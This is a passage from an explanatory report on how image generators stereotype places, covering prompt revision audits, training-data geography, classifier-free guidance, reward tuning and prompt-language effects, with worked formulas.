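No published study appears to have tested whether generating images of a place people have not visited lastingly changes what they believe about it. P1's remark about the fruit market was only a prediction. A proper test would ask people about an unfamiliar city before they generated images, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later, and would show a comparison group ordinary photographs of the same city. It would need specific questions, such as how many residents live in high-rise buildings or how much of the city is poor. Asking people whether they felt they knew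 the city would not be enough, since *Before Sunrise* changed students' impressions of Vienna without making it feel more familiar.

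## How automatic prompt revision adds clichés

A user may leave ideas about Finland absorbed from films or the news out of a prompt and type only "a lawyer in Finland", but automatic prompt revision can still add clichés. Urman and colleagues audited this step in three commercial systems and give several examples. For the Finnish lawyer, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 returned a revised prompt with a dark suit, a briefcase, snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. DALL·E 3's revision of "an opposition politician in Australia" put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground. "A person doing sports in Egypt" was revised to a runner beside the Nile, with pyramids in the background.

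These additions are plausible, since it does snow in Finland and people do jog in Cairo. One revised prompt can't show whether a system adds snow occasionally or nearly every time, so Urman and colleagues collected thousands. They wrote the original prompts themselves, naming a country in all but a baseline set, so the results concern only the software.

### Why companies revise prompts

OpenAI introduced automatic prompt revision with DALL·E 3 in 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists it alongside blocklists and the classifiers that screen requests. Jun's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* cites the card for three reasons OpenAI revises prompts: to make descriptions fuller, to remove the names of public figures and to vary the people shown, who had previously tended to be white, young and female.

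Automatic prompt revision did vary the people shown. Jun asked for images of a man, a woman and a person in six languages, and 66% of the revised prompts mentioned an ethnicity, although none of the originals had. Jun found the resulting faces more diverse than those from other image generators. One revision that Urman and colleagues reproduce turns "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. OpenAI acknowledged that revisions may contain social biases or create new ones, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*.

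When a prompt names a place, revision tends to add the scenery found on postcards. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page from when the company offered DALL·E 3 through its cloud service, uses the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The revised version adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, the water of Puget Sound and snow on Mount Rainier. The original prompt included neither a sunset nor weather clear enough to see the mountain, though many users would prefer the revised painting, and a Seattle skyline without the Space Needle would look odd.

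There is a reasonable case for additions like these, since a user who types "in Finland" presumably wants the picture to look Finnish, and a lawyer in a plain office could be anywhere. A language model that has to make the scene more specific tends to choose details that its training text often links with the country, so for Finland it is more likely to add snow than a car park. The additions become repetitive if the system revises each request separately, because it has no record of how many other Finnish scenes it has already added snow to.

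### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday people and situations, such as a couple, a party or a person doing sports, on topics ranging from family life and advertising to politics and policing. They submitted each description once in English with no country, as a baseline, and then once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a country. The prompts for Switzerland, for example, are in German, French and Italian, and those for India are in English and Hindi. The full set, which the researchers call WORLDVIEW, contains 8,960 prompts.

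The researchers sent the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, to Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and saved the revised prompts. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned all their revisions in English. GPT Image 1.5 sometimes revised a prompt in its original language, so they machine-translated those revisions back into English.

The results may not fully apply to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's newer image models. For GPT Image 1.5, the researchers could choose which language model revised the prompts, and they chose GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money. ChatGPT may use a larger model, which might write less formulaic descriptions or simply longer ones. The audit also did not cover the GPT Image 2.5 models that OpenAI now offers developers.

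DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 66% of those about Taiwan, even after repeated attempts, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Its Chinese results therefore cover a somewhat different mix of scenes from its American ones.

The benchmark is also limited to countries and does not cover individual cities or districts. Cameroon is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa, and Mexico is the only one from Latin America. The benchmark does not include Hong Kong.

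### Two scores for a revised prompt

The first score, contextual markedness, measures how much naming a country changes the revised prompt. A program converts two texts into embeddings: the revision of "a lawyer in Finland" and the revision of "a lawyer". If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, then

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a* drawn as an arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. For the lists (5, 0) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 20 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 20/25, or 0.8, and the markedness is 0.2. Two identical texts would have a markedness of 0.

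A high score does not necessarily indicate a problem. A scene in Finland should differ somewhat from a scene in no particular country, and a well-chosen detail would raise the score as much as a cliché. Part of the score is also due to chance, because a language model rarely revises the same prompt in exactly the same way twice.

The second score, cultural flattening, comes closer to the problem. It averages two shares:

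flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A word is distinctive of a country if revisions use it often for that country and seldom for others. Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive of the country. Spread is the share of the country's revised prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. The researchers removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks, such as "Cairo" and "Matterhorn", before counting. Naming a place therefore doesn't raise the score, but the score can miss clichés that consist of a famous landmark.

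Suppose 18% of the words inserted for a country are distinctive (a prevalence of 0.18) and 90% of its prompts contain one of the top ten (a spread of 0.90). Flattening is the average of the two, 0.54. Urman and colleagues say that averaging penalises an imbalance between the two parts. An arithmetic mean does this only weakly, because a high spread offsets a low prevalence point for point. A country with 0.54 on both measures would get the same score.

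A geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two shares, would penalise imbalance much more. For the same example, it gives √(0.18 × 0.90), or about 0.40. The choice of mean can reverse a ranking. An invented country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.50 has an arithmetic mean of 0.45, below the first country's 0.54, but a geometric mean of about 0.45, above the first country's 0.40.

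The researchers kept the arithmetic mean and checked whether the rankings depended on how strictly they defined a distinctive word or how many top words they counted. The rankings stayed broadly similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.91.

### Which countries the revisions change most

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, prompted in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa followed closely. So when a user names no country, the revised prompt is closest to one for an American scene.

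Part of the gap may come from language. The baseline, American and British prompts were in English, while those for Finland were in Finnish or Swedish. Jun found that when a prompt was in Burmese, DALL·E 3's revision often described a Burmese person, even though the prompt mentioned neither the language nor the country. A Finnish prompt could therefore push the revision towards Finland through both its language and the country's name. Length does not explain the differences, because the correlation between markedness and the length of the revised prompt was almost zero.

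The countries ranked differently on flattening. The Swiss and Nordic pairings scored highest. Finland prompted in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

The worked example above resembles these high scorers. Only 15% to 22% of their inserted vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of their prompts. The use of an arithmetic mean helps explain why Switzerland ranks so high, and a geometric mean might have ranked it lower. Even so, a Swiss scene about politics or advertising was very likely to receive an Alpine word such as "chalet" or "snow".

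By contrast, revisions for China, Ukraine and Romania used more distinctive words but mostly kept them to relevant scenes. In prompts about China, for example, a dumpling is relevant to a dinner scene, but a dragon would only be decoration in a tax office.

The words themselves are often familiar. The table lists some of the ten most distinctive words for four countries.

| Country | Among the top ten in all three systems | Among the top ten in one or two |
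|---|---|---|
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, pine, forest, Nordic | birch, northern, lake |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, desert, galabeya (a long robe) | sphinx, pharaonic, felucca (a sailing boat), mosque |
| Mexico | papel picado (cut-paper banners), tacos, colonial | sombrero, mariachi, cactus |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, palm, thobe and abaya (robes), Islamic | dune, ghutra (a headdress), calligraphy |

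Urman and colleagues conclude that revision reduces Egypt to its pharaohs and Finland to its winter, and that the same patterns recur in all three systems. The lists mostly support this, with some variation. For example, GPT Image 1.5's top ten for Mexico doesn't include "sombrero" but does include "mural" and "talavera", a kind of painted pottery. Two of the three systems come from OpenAI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than agreement among systems from three companies would be.

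Not every word in the lists is a mistake. Many people in Saudi Arabia wear thobes and abayas, so a picture of a Riyadh office without them might be less accurate. A desert background for every kind of scene is harder to justify.

The word lists for Taiwan and China come closest to describing a cyberpunk city. "Neon" is among Taiwan's ten most distinctive words in all three systems, and it is first on GPT Image 1.5's list for mainland China, which also includes "skyscraper". The revision may therefore add neon to a prompt that didn't mention it. It is not known whether the same happens with Hong Kong, for which P5 deliberately typed "cyber punk".

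In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) requested images of people from about two hundred nationalities doing typical activities. The images often showed traditional dress, even where it was impractical for the activity, and the revised prompts commonly contained the added word "traditional". This suggests that prompt revision contributed to the stereotype, but the image model might have drawn traditional dress without the added word.

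### Do the added words change the picture?

The same doubt applies to the lists of words for Finland and Egypt. If image models already associate Egypt with pyramids, a revised prompt that mentions pyramids may change nothing. For the commercial systems, the evidence that revised prompts affect the pictures is only correlational. Urman and colleagues had a visual question answering model (VQA, a program that describes images in words) describe the finished pictures, then looked for the words most distinctive of each country. On average, fewer than half of those words (33% to 46%, depending on the system) were also among the most distinctive in the revised prompts.

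To separate the effect of prompt revision from the image model's own bias, the researchers used SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev, which have no revision step. They gave both models each scene twice, once with the original prompt and once with GPT Image 1.5's revision of it, and kept the image settings the same. Any bias in the image model would affect both pictures, so a consistent difference between them must come from the revised text. The researchers did this for the US, the UK, Australia and India, all in English, so that a change of language could not affect the results.

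Revision made the pictures more clichéd. Average flattening in the image descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2 dev. These scores are the sum of prevalence and spread, while the text scores are their average, so the image scores can exceed 1, as the UK's did in FLUX.2 dev (1.29). On the text scale, the increases would be from about 0.37 to 0.43 and from about 0.42 to 0.49.

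The averages also conceal how unevenly the four countries responded.

| Country | SDXL Lightning, original → revised | FLUX.2 dev, original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.72 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 1.29 |
| Australia | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 → 1.02 | 1.01 → 1.03 |
| United States | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.64 |

The UK accounts for about half of the total increase in SDXL Lightning and four-fifths in FLUX.2 dev. With only four countries, Urman and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance.

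After the prompts were revised, the share of descriptions of FLUX.2 dev's British pictures that mentioned "jack", as in Union Jack, rose from 12% to 40%. "Rain" rose from 0% to 9%, and "decker", from double-decker buses, from 6% to 16%. In the Australian pictures, "desert" rose from 0% to 14%. For each model, at least 13 words became significantly more common and only one or two became less common. This count slightly overstates the effect, because it includes "union" and "jack" separately even though they refer to the same flag.

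These are large relative increases, and they came from changing only the text. But most pictures still lack the cliché in question. Even after revision, 60% of FLUX.2 dev's British scenes had no "jack" in their descriptions. A user who asks for one picture of Britain may well get one with no flag, rain or bus.

India was a partial exception. The image models already added Indian markers when given the original prompts. FLUX.2 dev's pictures, for example, featured bindis (decorative marks on the forehead), dhotis (wrapped cloth garments) and curry. Revision mainly added others, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on floors at festivals). Urman and colleagues say India's flattening increased only slightly because it was already near the maximum, although the UK reached a higher value, 1.29.

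Revision also removed some details from SDXL Lightning's pictures of India. "Doorway" fell from 20% of descriptions to 6%, and "unpaved" from 7% to none. For someone worried that image models make India look poor, fewer dirt roads may be an improvement, even if revision adds marigolds. Anyone deciding whether to switch revision off would have to weigh the clichés it adds against the ones it removes.

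### How far the causal result reaches

The test shows that revised prompts can make pictures more clichéd, but it used only two image models, both of which people can run themselves, and text from one revising model. OpenAI's and Google's image models may follow the added words more closely because they routinely receive such text, or their defaults may be strong enough that revision changes the pictures less.

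The sample of four English-speaking countries is a poor fit for the study, whose most stereotyped examples are Swiss and Nordic. The researchers therefore added a case study of Switzerland. They compared pictures from prompts translated into German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from revised versions of those English prompts. Comparing the last two sets separates the effect of revision from that of language. Revision added words such as "fondue", "lederhosen" and "watchtower". The researchers did not remove pictures in which the image model had failed to interpret the translated prompt, so their estimate of the language effect is less reliable than their estimate of the revision effect.

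The machine descriptions are another weakness, because a VQA model might mention a flag more readily than an ordinary brick wall, or recognise British symbols more readily than Cameroonian ones. The paired design limits this problem, since the same model described both pictures in each pair. In what they call an informal check, the researchers also compared 150 pictures with their descriptions and found no case in which the VQA model had invented a stereotype. Revised prompts also led to slightly longer descriptions of FLUX.2 dev's pictures, by a median of seven words. This makes any given word slightly more likely to appear, but it could hardly account for a flag becoming more than three times as common.

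An image generator with no prompt revision step may still use a language model. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) classes FLUX.2 among the newer systems that use one to interpret the prompt before drawing. These systems can contain a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. The language model may then pass on its interpretation as an embedding rather than as a rewritten prompt that people can read.

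Park and colleagues tested the effect on occupations such as "a botanist". Removing the system prompt weakened the links between the embeddings and gender. When they converted the embeddings back into text, they found gendered words that the prompts had not contained, and the demographic details in that text matched those in the images 64% of the time. Their evidence is about people, and a system prompt might affect streets and buildings differently. Still, some of the clichés that Urman and colleagues attribute to FLUX.2 dev itself in their audit could come from the way a language model processes the prompt.

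### Words the user never sees

Developers can often read the revised prompt, and some can turn revision off. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers can disable it for models that use it by default, and Google Cloud lists the audited version of Imagen 4 among them. Google Cloud returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft did not let developers disable revision for DALL·E 3. Developers can also lose access to the revised text. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

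Ordinary users have had less information about how their prompts were revised. In 2023 Jun could read DALL·E 3's revisions only because ChatGPT happened to use them as filenames for saved images, where most people would not think to look.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how hidden revision affects people who want a specific image. They gave 1,893 participants a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. Each participant used the older DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with revision mostly suppressed, or DALL·E 3 with its normal revision by GPT-4. Participants were not told that the software might change their prompts. DALL·E 3 brought people closer to the target than DALL·E 2 did, but normal revision erased 58% of that gain.

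Those participants could see the target beside their results, so they knew when a picture was wrong and could try other words. Even so, they did worse when a language model altered what they wrote. A person picturing Egypt for the first time has no target image. If pyramids appear behind the runner, that person will naturally conclude that Cairo looks like that, or at least that the image model found many such photographs. They can't tell that automatic revision added the pyramids to their prompt.

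Because the revised prompt is hidden, users also can't tell whether a detail they didn't ask for came from the revision or from the image model. If they request the same scene again, the new revision may well add the same words, and the second picture will then seem to confirm the first.

Showing users the revised prompt would help them notice some of these clichés. Someone who read "snow-dusted buildings" might remember that Finland isn't always snowy. It would help much less with the lederhosen in the Swiss case study, which are better known as Bavarian and Austrian dress. A person who has never been to the Alps could read the word and see the picture without noticing anything wrong.

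## How training data and sampling produce typical scenes

Urman and colleagues found bindis and curry in pictures of India even when they gave the image model an unrevised prompt. Image models therefore add clichés of their own. The clichés could come from the captioned training pictures or from sampling, the procedure that turns random noise into an image.

### Where the training pictures come from

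Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, estimated how often each country appears in three large collections of captioned images that developers commonly use to train image models. They sampled up to a million images of each of 20 common subjects, including houses, roads, kitchens, beaches and flags.

The researchers worked from the captions because web images rarely carry reliable location data. Matching captions against a list of place names works badly, since "Buffalo" may be an animal and "Cambridge" is a city in both Britain and the United States, so a language model picked out the place names in each caption. It then used the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, to choose a country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, about 91% of the countries it chose were correct, and it found about 93% of those it should have. Another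 program discarded images that did not show the subject being studied, such as a family portrait whose caption mentions a house.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. Countries with larger economies appeared more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between a country's share of captions and its total GDP. In the largest English collection, the share's correlations with population (0.26) and GDP per person (0.22) were much weaker.

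The shares also differ from real-world figures. For houses, 47.5% of countries appeared less than two-thirds as often as those figures would suggest. The shares vary considerably by caption language. South America's share rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions, and Japan was the most common country in Japanese ones.

More than half of the English captions named no location, so these figures describe a minority of the images. Captions for indoor scenes lacked locations most often. Depending on the collection, 82% to 88% of kitchen captions contained no clue to where the kitchen was.

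A caption also doesn't show whose view of a country the photograph represents. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that web images of African countries often reflect Western perspectives instead of local ones. Some of the 3.8% may therefore be safari pictures and news photographs, like those that shape a distant user's own impressions.

### Realistic pictures that cover little of a country

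Basu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early model trained on the English part of one of these collections. For each subject and country, they generated 250 images from a prompt such as "photo of a house in Mexico". They compared these with real photographs from the collection, using only those with short captions so that the descriptions would be more alike.

The comparison used two measures, precision and recall. A program converts every image into an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real photographs, so high precision means that the generated images look plausible. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated images, so high recall means that the generated images together cover the variety in the photographs.

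In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of Hong Kong, 40 show harbour views, 30 show markets and 30 show housing estates. A model that produced the full range of harbour views and nothing else would have 100% precision but only 40% recall. If it produced almost the same harbour view every time, recall would be even lower, because most of the harbour photographs would also fall outside its range.

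Stable Diffusion 1.3 had moderate to high precision and near-zero recall across countries and continents. By a separate estimate of the effective number of distinct images in a set, the real photographs were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones.

Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The prompts named only a subject and a country, whereas even a short caption can mention a season, an event or a street. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that web photographs show things in many settings, while the generated images were often close-ups. Still, someone who has never been to Mexico will probably write a prompt much like the ones in the test, so the lack of variety matters even if a more detailed prompt would reduce it.

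### The default when a prompt names no place

When a user asks for "a kitchen", the result depends most on training images of kitchens with captions that name no location. Nobody knows where most of those kitchens are, so researchers have instead examined the images that models generate.

An early study, Basu, Babu and Pruthi's *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well images made by DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion reflected their own surroundings. The images showed ten common things, such as a house, a road, a wedding and a city.

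When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. The United States (3.35) and India (about 3.2) were the only countries above 3, while Japan and Greece were below 2. Americans and Canadians rated DALL·E 2's images of houses 3.95 on average, compared with 2.09 among everyone else. Naming the participant's country in the prompt raised the overall average to 3.49.

A simple default toward rich countries does not explain India's score. Basu, Babu and Pruthi found that the ratings correlated with population (0.64) but not with GDP per person. However, South Africa was the only African country in the study, and people in different countries may use a five-point scale differently.

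Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared generated images with one another instead of using ratings. They had Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures of an object from a prompt that named no place, then more pictures of the same object "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They averaged the embeddings for each continent and checked which average was closest to each picture from the first set. The North American average was closest for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens.

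These percentages are easy to misread because the options did not include Europe, South America or Oceania. A kitchen that looked German would probably have counted as North American. The comparison also used the model's own version of a North American kitchen, which may be a cliché.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, but newer models show a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompts covered 36 subjects, such as houses, landmarks, chefs and weddings, and named either China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, the United States or no country at all.

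The researchers sorted each model's images into groups of similar pictures and compared how each country's images were spread across the groups. Images from prompts that named no country were most similar to American ones (0.892, where higher values mean greater similarity), about as similar as Chinese and Korean images were to each other (0.888). The study again included no European country, so its results don't show whether the default is American or more broadly Western.

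The test also covered whether images looked modern or traditional. In all five models, images tended to look modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals often looked modern in these images but tended to look traditional in images of most other countries. Adding a country to a prompt may therefore change the period an image appears to show as well as the location.

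The default to American scenes matters less when a prompt names Hong Kong than when it says only "a street", because the place name rules out most American streets. The default may still affect details that the name influences only weakly, such as the kitchen in a Hong Kong flat. For a named place, the more important question is why one version of it keeps appearing.

### How guidance favours the most recognisable scene

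One answer is a sampling technique called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). As the model removes noise from an image, it makes two estimates of the noise at each step, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. The difference between them indicates what the prompt contributes, and guidance exaggerates that difference:

guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × estimate with prompt − *w* × estimate without prompt

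The number *w* sets the strength of the guidance. At *w* = 0, the model uses the estimate with the prompt. Suppose that for one spot in the picture the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At *w* = 2, the guided estimate is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. Guidance has tripled the prompt's effect on the estimate, from 0.2 to 0.6. Ho and Salimans trained one network to produce both estimates by withholding the description at random.

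They designed the technique to make individual images clearer, and accepted less variety in return. The reason for the trade is easiest to see in an idealised version, in which a scene's share of the results depends on two things:

share ∝ how common the scene is × (how strongly it suggests the prompt)^(*w* + 1)

Suppose that three scenes are equally common in a model's training images but differ in how strongly they suggest "Hong Kong", with weights of 60 for a neon-lit street, 30 for a street market and 10 for a housing estate that could be in any of several cities. With *w* = 2, guidance raises the weights to the third power, giving 216,000, 27,000 and 1,000. The neon-lit street's share rises from 60% to about 89%, while the market's falls from 30% to 11% and the housing estate's from 10% to 0.4%.

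| Scene | No guidance (*w* = 0) | Second power (*w* = 1) | Third power (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon-lit street | 60% | 78.3% | 88.5% |
| Street market | 30% | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| Housing estate | 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The neon street dominates, though it is no more common than the other two, because guidance favours features that distinguish a place from others. A housing estate can be typical of how people live in Hong Kong without being a good clue that the picture shows Hong Kong. Guidance would also favour a famous landmark, since few other places have it.

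Real systems only approximate these shares. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues proved in *What does guidance do?* (2024) that guidance does not sample from the idealised distribution. In the simplified cases they analysed, stronger guidance pushed images towards the edge of what the prompt allows, and very strong guidance pushed them beyond it, which may explain why high settings distort pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran's *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) showed that two standard sampling methods can give different results from the same model and guidance strength, and that neither matches the idealised distribution.

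In the idealised version, if two kinds of image are equally common and suggest the prompt equally well, raising their weights to a power leaves the split at 50–50. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that in practice guidance would make one kind more common, because it also draws images towards a single central example, the one the model would produce if it started from no noise.

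They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent open model, using prompts that gave a near-even split between two outcomes without guidance, such as a subject that faced left about half the time. They predicted which outcome guidance would favor by generating an image from noise with its large-scale structure removed. They then made 512 images at each guidance strength, starting from the same 512 noise patterns. As guidance increased, the predicted outcome became more common, but the other still appeared even at high settings. This suggests that guidance would make a neon street more frequent but would not put one in every image.

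That experiment involved flowers and left-facing subjects, so it offers at most indirect evidence about places. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) provide closer evidence in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. They varied the guidance strength in several versions of Stable Diffusion while asking for 27 everyday objects in six world regions, with prompts such as "a car in Africa". In every region, settings that gave more realistic images or a better match to the prompt tended to give less variety.

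In a separate test on general captions, images from most models stopped becoming more realistic once guidance passed about 7.5, where 1 means no guidance. At that setting, more than 99% of the results in the idealised Hong Kong example would show the neon street.

Each comparison changed the guidance but kept the model the same, so these experiments show that guidance itself reduces variety, but not that the remaining images are stereotypical. Astolfi and colleagues suggest that maximising realism might worsen stereotypes, but they infer this from the loss of variety and the widening gaps between regions, and did not ask anyone whether the pictures were clichéd.

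In the same study, generating several images and keeping those that best matched the prompt also made the results more alike, though less than guidance did. A service that discards its weaker images before showing the user a picture could have the same effect. None of these experiments included ChatGPT Images or Nano Banana, so the strength of the effect in the most widely used services is unknown.

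### Tuning for attractive pictures

When developers train an image model further on human feedback, they often use a reward model, a program that has learned which images people prefer. The reward model scores each new picture, and the developers adjust the image model to earn higher scores. Astolfi and colleagues point out that a single good image satisfies this goal. Because each picture is scored separately, a model that draws the same attractive street every time is not penalized.

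*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward model's biases make this worse. One widely used reward model favours smooth, glossy images. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt for a minimalist picture produced an oily, overworked image that a person scored low and the reward model scored high. Tuning towards such scores teaches the image model to produce the glossy style whether or not it suits the prompt.

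To measure the loss of variety, Chen and colleagues wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different people, artistic styles, layouts or lighting. Models tuned with existing methods still tended to produce similar faces, styles and tones. This is a more serious fault than producing similar images when a prompt leaves the details open, because a user who asks for a plain street under a grey sky may still get a polished one.

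*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the same loss of variety "diversity collapse" and cites earlier research in which it often resulted from tuning a model too far toward a higher score. Moderate tuning may therefore reduce variety much less than the extreme cases researchers use to demonstrate the problem.

There is fairly good evidence that heavy tuning can narrow a model's output, but it concerns faces, styles and lighting. None of the experiments tested whether tuning also makes images of a named place, such as Hong Kong, more clichéd. This could happen if raters preferred images of cyberpunk streets.

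### The language of the prompt

The language a prompt is written in affects the image, separately from what the prompt means. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, measured this effect by having seven image models generate people of 171 nationalities and other cultural identities, using prompts such as "A photo of a German person". Native speakers translated the prompts into 13 other languages, and the researchers kept the random seed, which determines the starting noise, the same throughout.

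SoS stands for "surface over semantics", where the surface is the language of the prompt and the semantics is its meaning. For a picture of a German person requested in Finnish, the score is

SoS = similarity to the average picture of Germans − similarity to the average picture from Finnish prompts

Each average is an embedding computed from the images of all seven models. If the two similarities were 0.70 and 0.75, the score would be −0.05. A negative score means the language of the request influenced the picture more than the nationality it named.

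Six of the seven models had small negative averages, from −0.007 to −0.048. The exception was AltDiffusion (0.05), a model designed for several languages. Even AltDiffusion followed the language more than the meaning for Finnish, Hindi and Amharic, which its developers had not explicitly trained it on. To check the score, the researchers had three people choose the culture that best described each of 450 images. The score agreed with their majority choice 74% of the time, or 79% with English prompts excluded.

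Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, even though they asked only for a person, a woman or a man. An image-captioning program found trees in more than 68% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from these prompts. The researchers' list of known stereotypes contained only one visual stereotype for Finland, the sauna, so the forests did not count as a match. A fixed list can easily miss a cliché that a viewer would recognise at once.

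The effect appears to arise as the model processes the text. In two models, Holtermann and colleagues generated images from the output of successive layers of the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into embeddings. Scores were near zero in the early layers for almost every language and generally became more negative in later ones. The researchers suggest that an encoder with little exposure to a language relies on surface clues. It may detect that a prompt is in Finnish without capturing its meaning.

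That would fit Basu and colleagues' finding that each language in multilingual training captions mostly accompanied pictures of countries where it is spoken. But prompts in a language the model was not built for do not always produce national stereotypes. Kandinsky 3, built for Russian and English, often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Amharic.

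The nationality, model and seed stayed the same, so the differences must come from the change of language, including any small shifts in meaning that translation introduced. The study mainly covers portraits, but it also used prompts for houses in seven languages, and the scores for houses correlated strongly with those for people (0.88).

The language of a prompt can add clichés from the wrong country. A Finnish prompt for a street in Nairobi might produce birch trees. Switching to the local language could make the picture look more local, but only by adding whatever the model associates with that language. Services that rewrite prompts in English may never pass the Finnish text to the image model, but the rewriting can also add snow and forests.

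### Whether more training pictures bring more variety

The evidence on training data is weaker than the evidence on guidance and language, because none of these studies trained the same model on different mixtures of pictures from each country. They compared countries that already differed in many ways. The content of the training pictures clearly matters, because a model learns details such as neon streets from them. It is less clear that a country's small share of those pictures explains why the results are so repetitive.

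Basu and colleagues found that countries with more training images also tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.54 in the largest English collection. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, bridges and scenic views. Mexico's pictures covered a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants. Additional photographs of a country can therefore repeat the same scenes, and a varied collection can still include unflattering clichés.

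The test of Stable Diffusion 1.3 is also evidence against a shortage of training images as the main cause. In the largest English collection, North America accounted for 42.8% of the captions with a location, yet near-zero recall was not limited to continents with few pictures. If scarcity were the main cause, American scenes should have covered far more of the real variety than African ones did. Guidance more plausibly explains a fault that affects every region, although Basu and colleagues did not vary it. Adding photographs of Hong Kong to the training data might therefore leave the neon street as dominant as before if sampling still favours the most recognisable scene.

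## How narrowly and how accurately a named city is shown

If sampling favours the most recognisable scene, people who repeatedly ask for the same city should keep getting the same picture. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened in their Vienna sessions, for which they wrote the prompt themselves. They recorded which landmark was in the foreground of each model's 30 images.

Counting the distinct landmarks would be misleading. A model that showed the cathedral and the opera house 15 times each would score two, the same as a model that showed the cathedral 29 times and the opera house once.

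### Counting landmarks by how evenly they appear

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and many of them use the Hill number, a count of categories weighted by how evenly they occur. If *p*ᵢ is the share of images that show landmark *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The order determines how much rare landmarks matter. At order 0, each landmark counts once, however seldom it appears. At order 2, rare landmarks add very little. Order 1 lies between the two. The formula doesn't work there, because it would divide by zero, but its value approaches a limit:

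*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four equally common landmarks give a Hill number of 4 at every order. A result of 2.5 means the images are more varied than if they showed two landmarks equally often, but less varied than if they showed three. The Hill number is therefore also called the effective number of categories.

GPT Image 1, a 2025 model, put St. Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground of 29 images and the Karlskirche, a baroque church, in one. The shares are 0.967 and 0.033, so the sum in the order-1 formula is 0.146. The Hill number is therefore e^0.146, or about 1.16, which means the images were barely more varied than if they had all shown the same landmark.

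Thirty images are too few to establish exactly how often the model shows the cathedral. If one in ten of its pictures showed something else, a set of 30 would still include at most one such picture about 18% of the time.

### Allowing for similar landmarks

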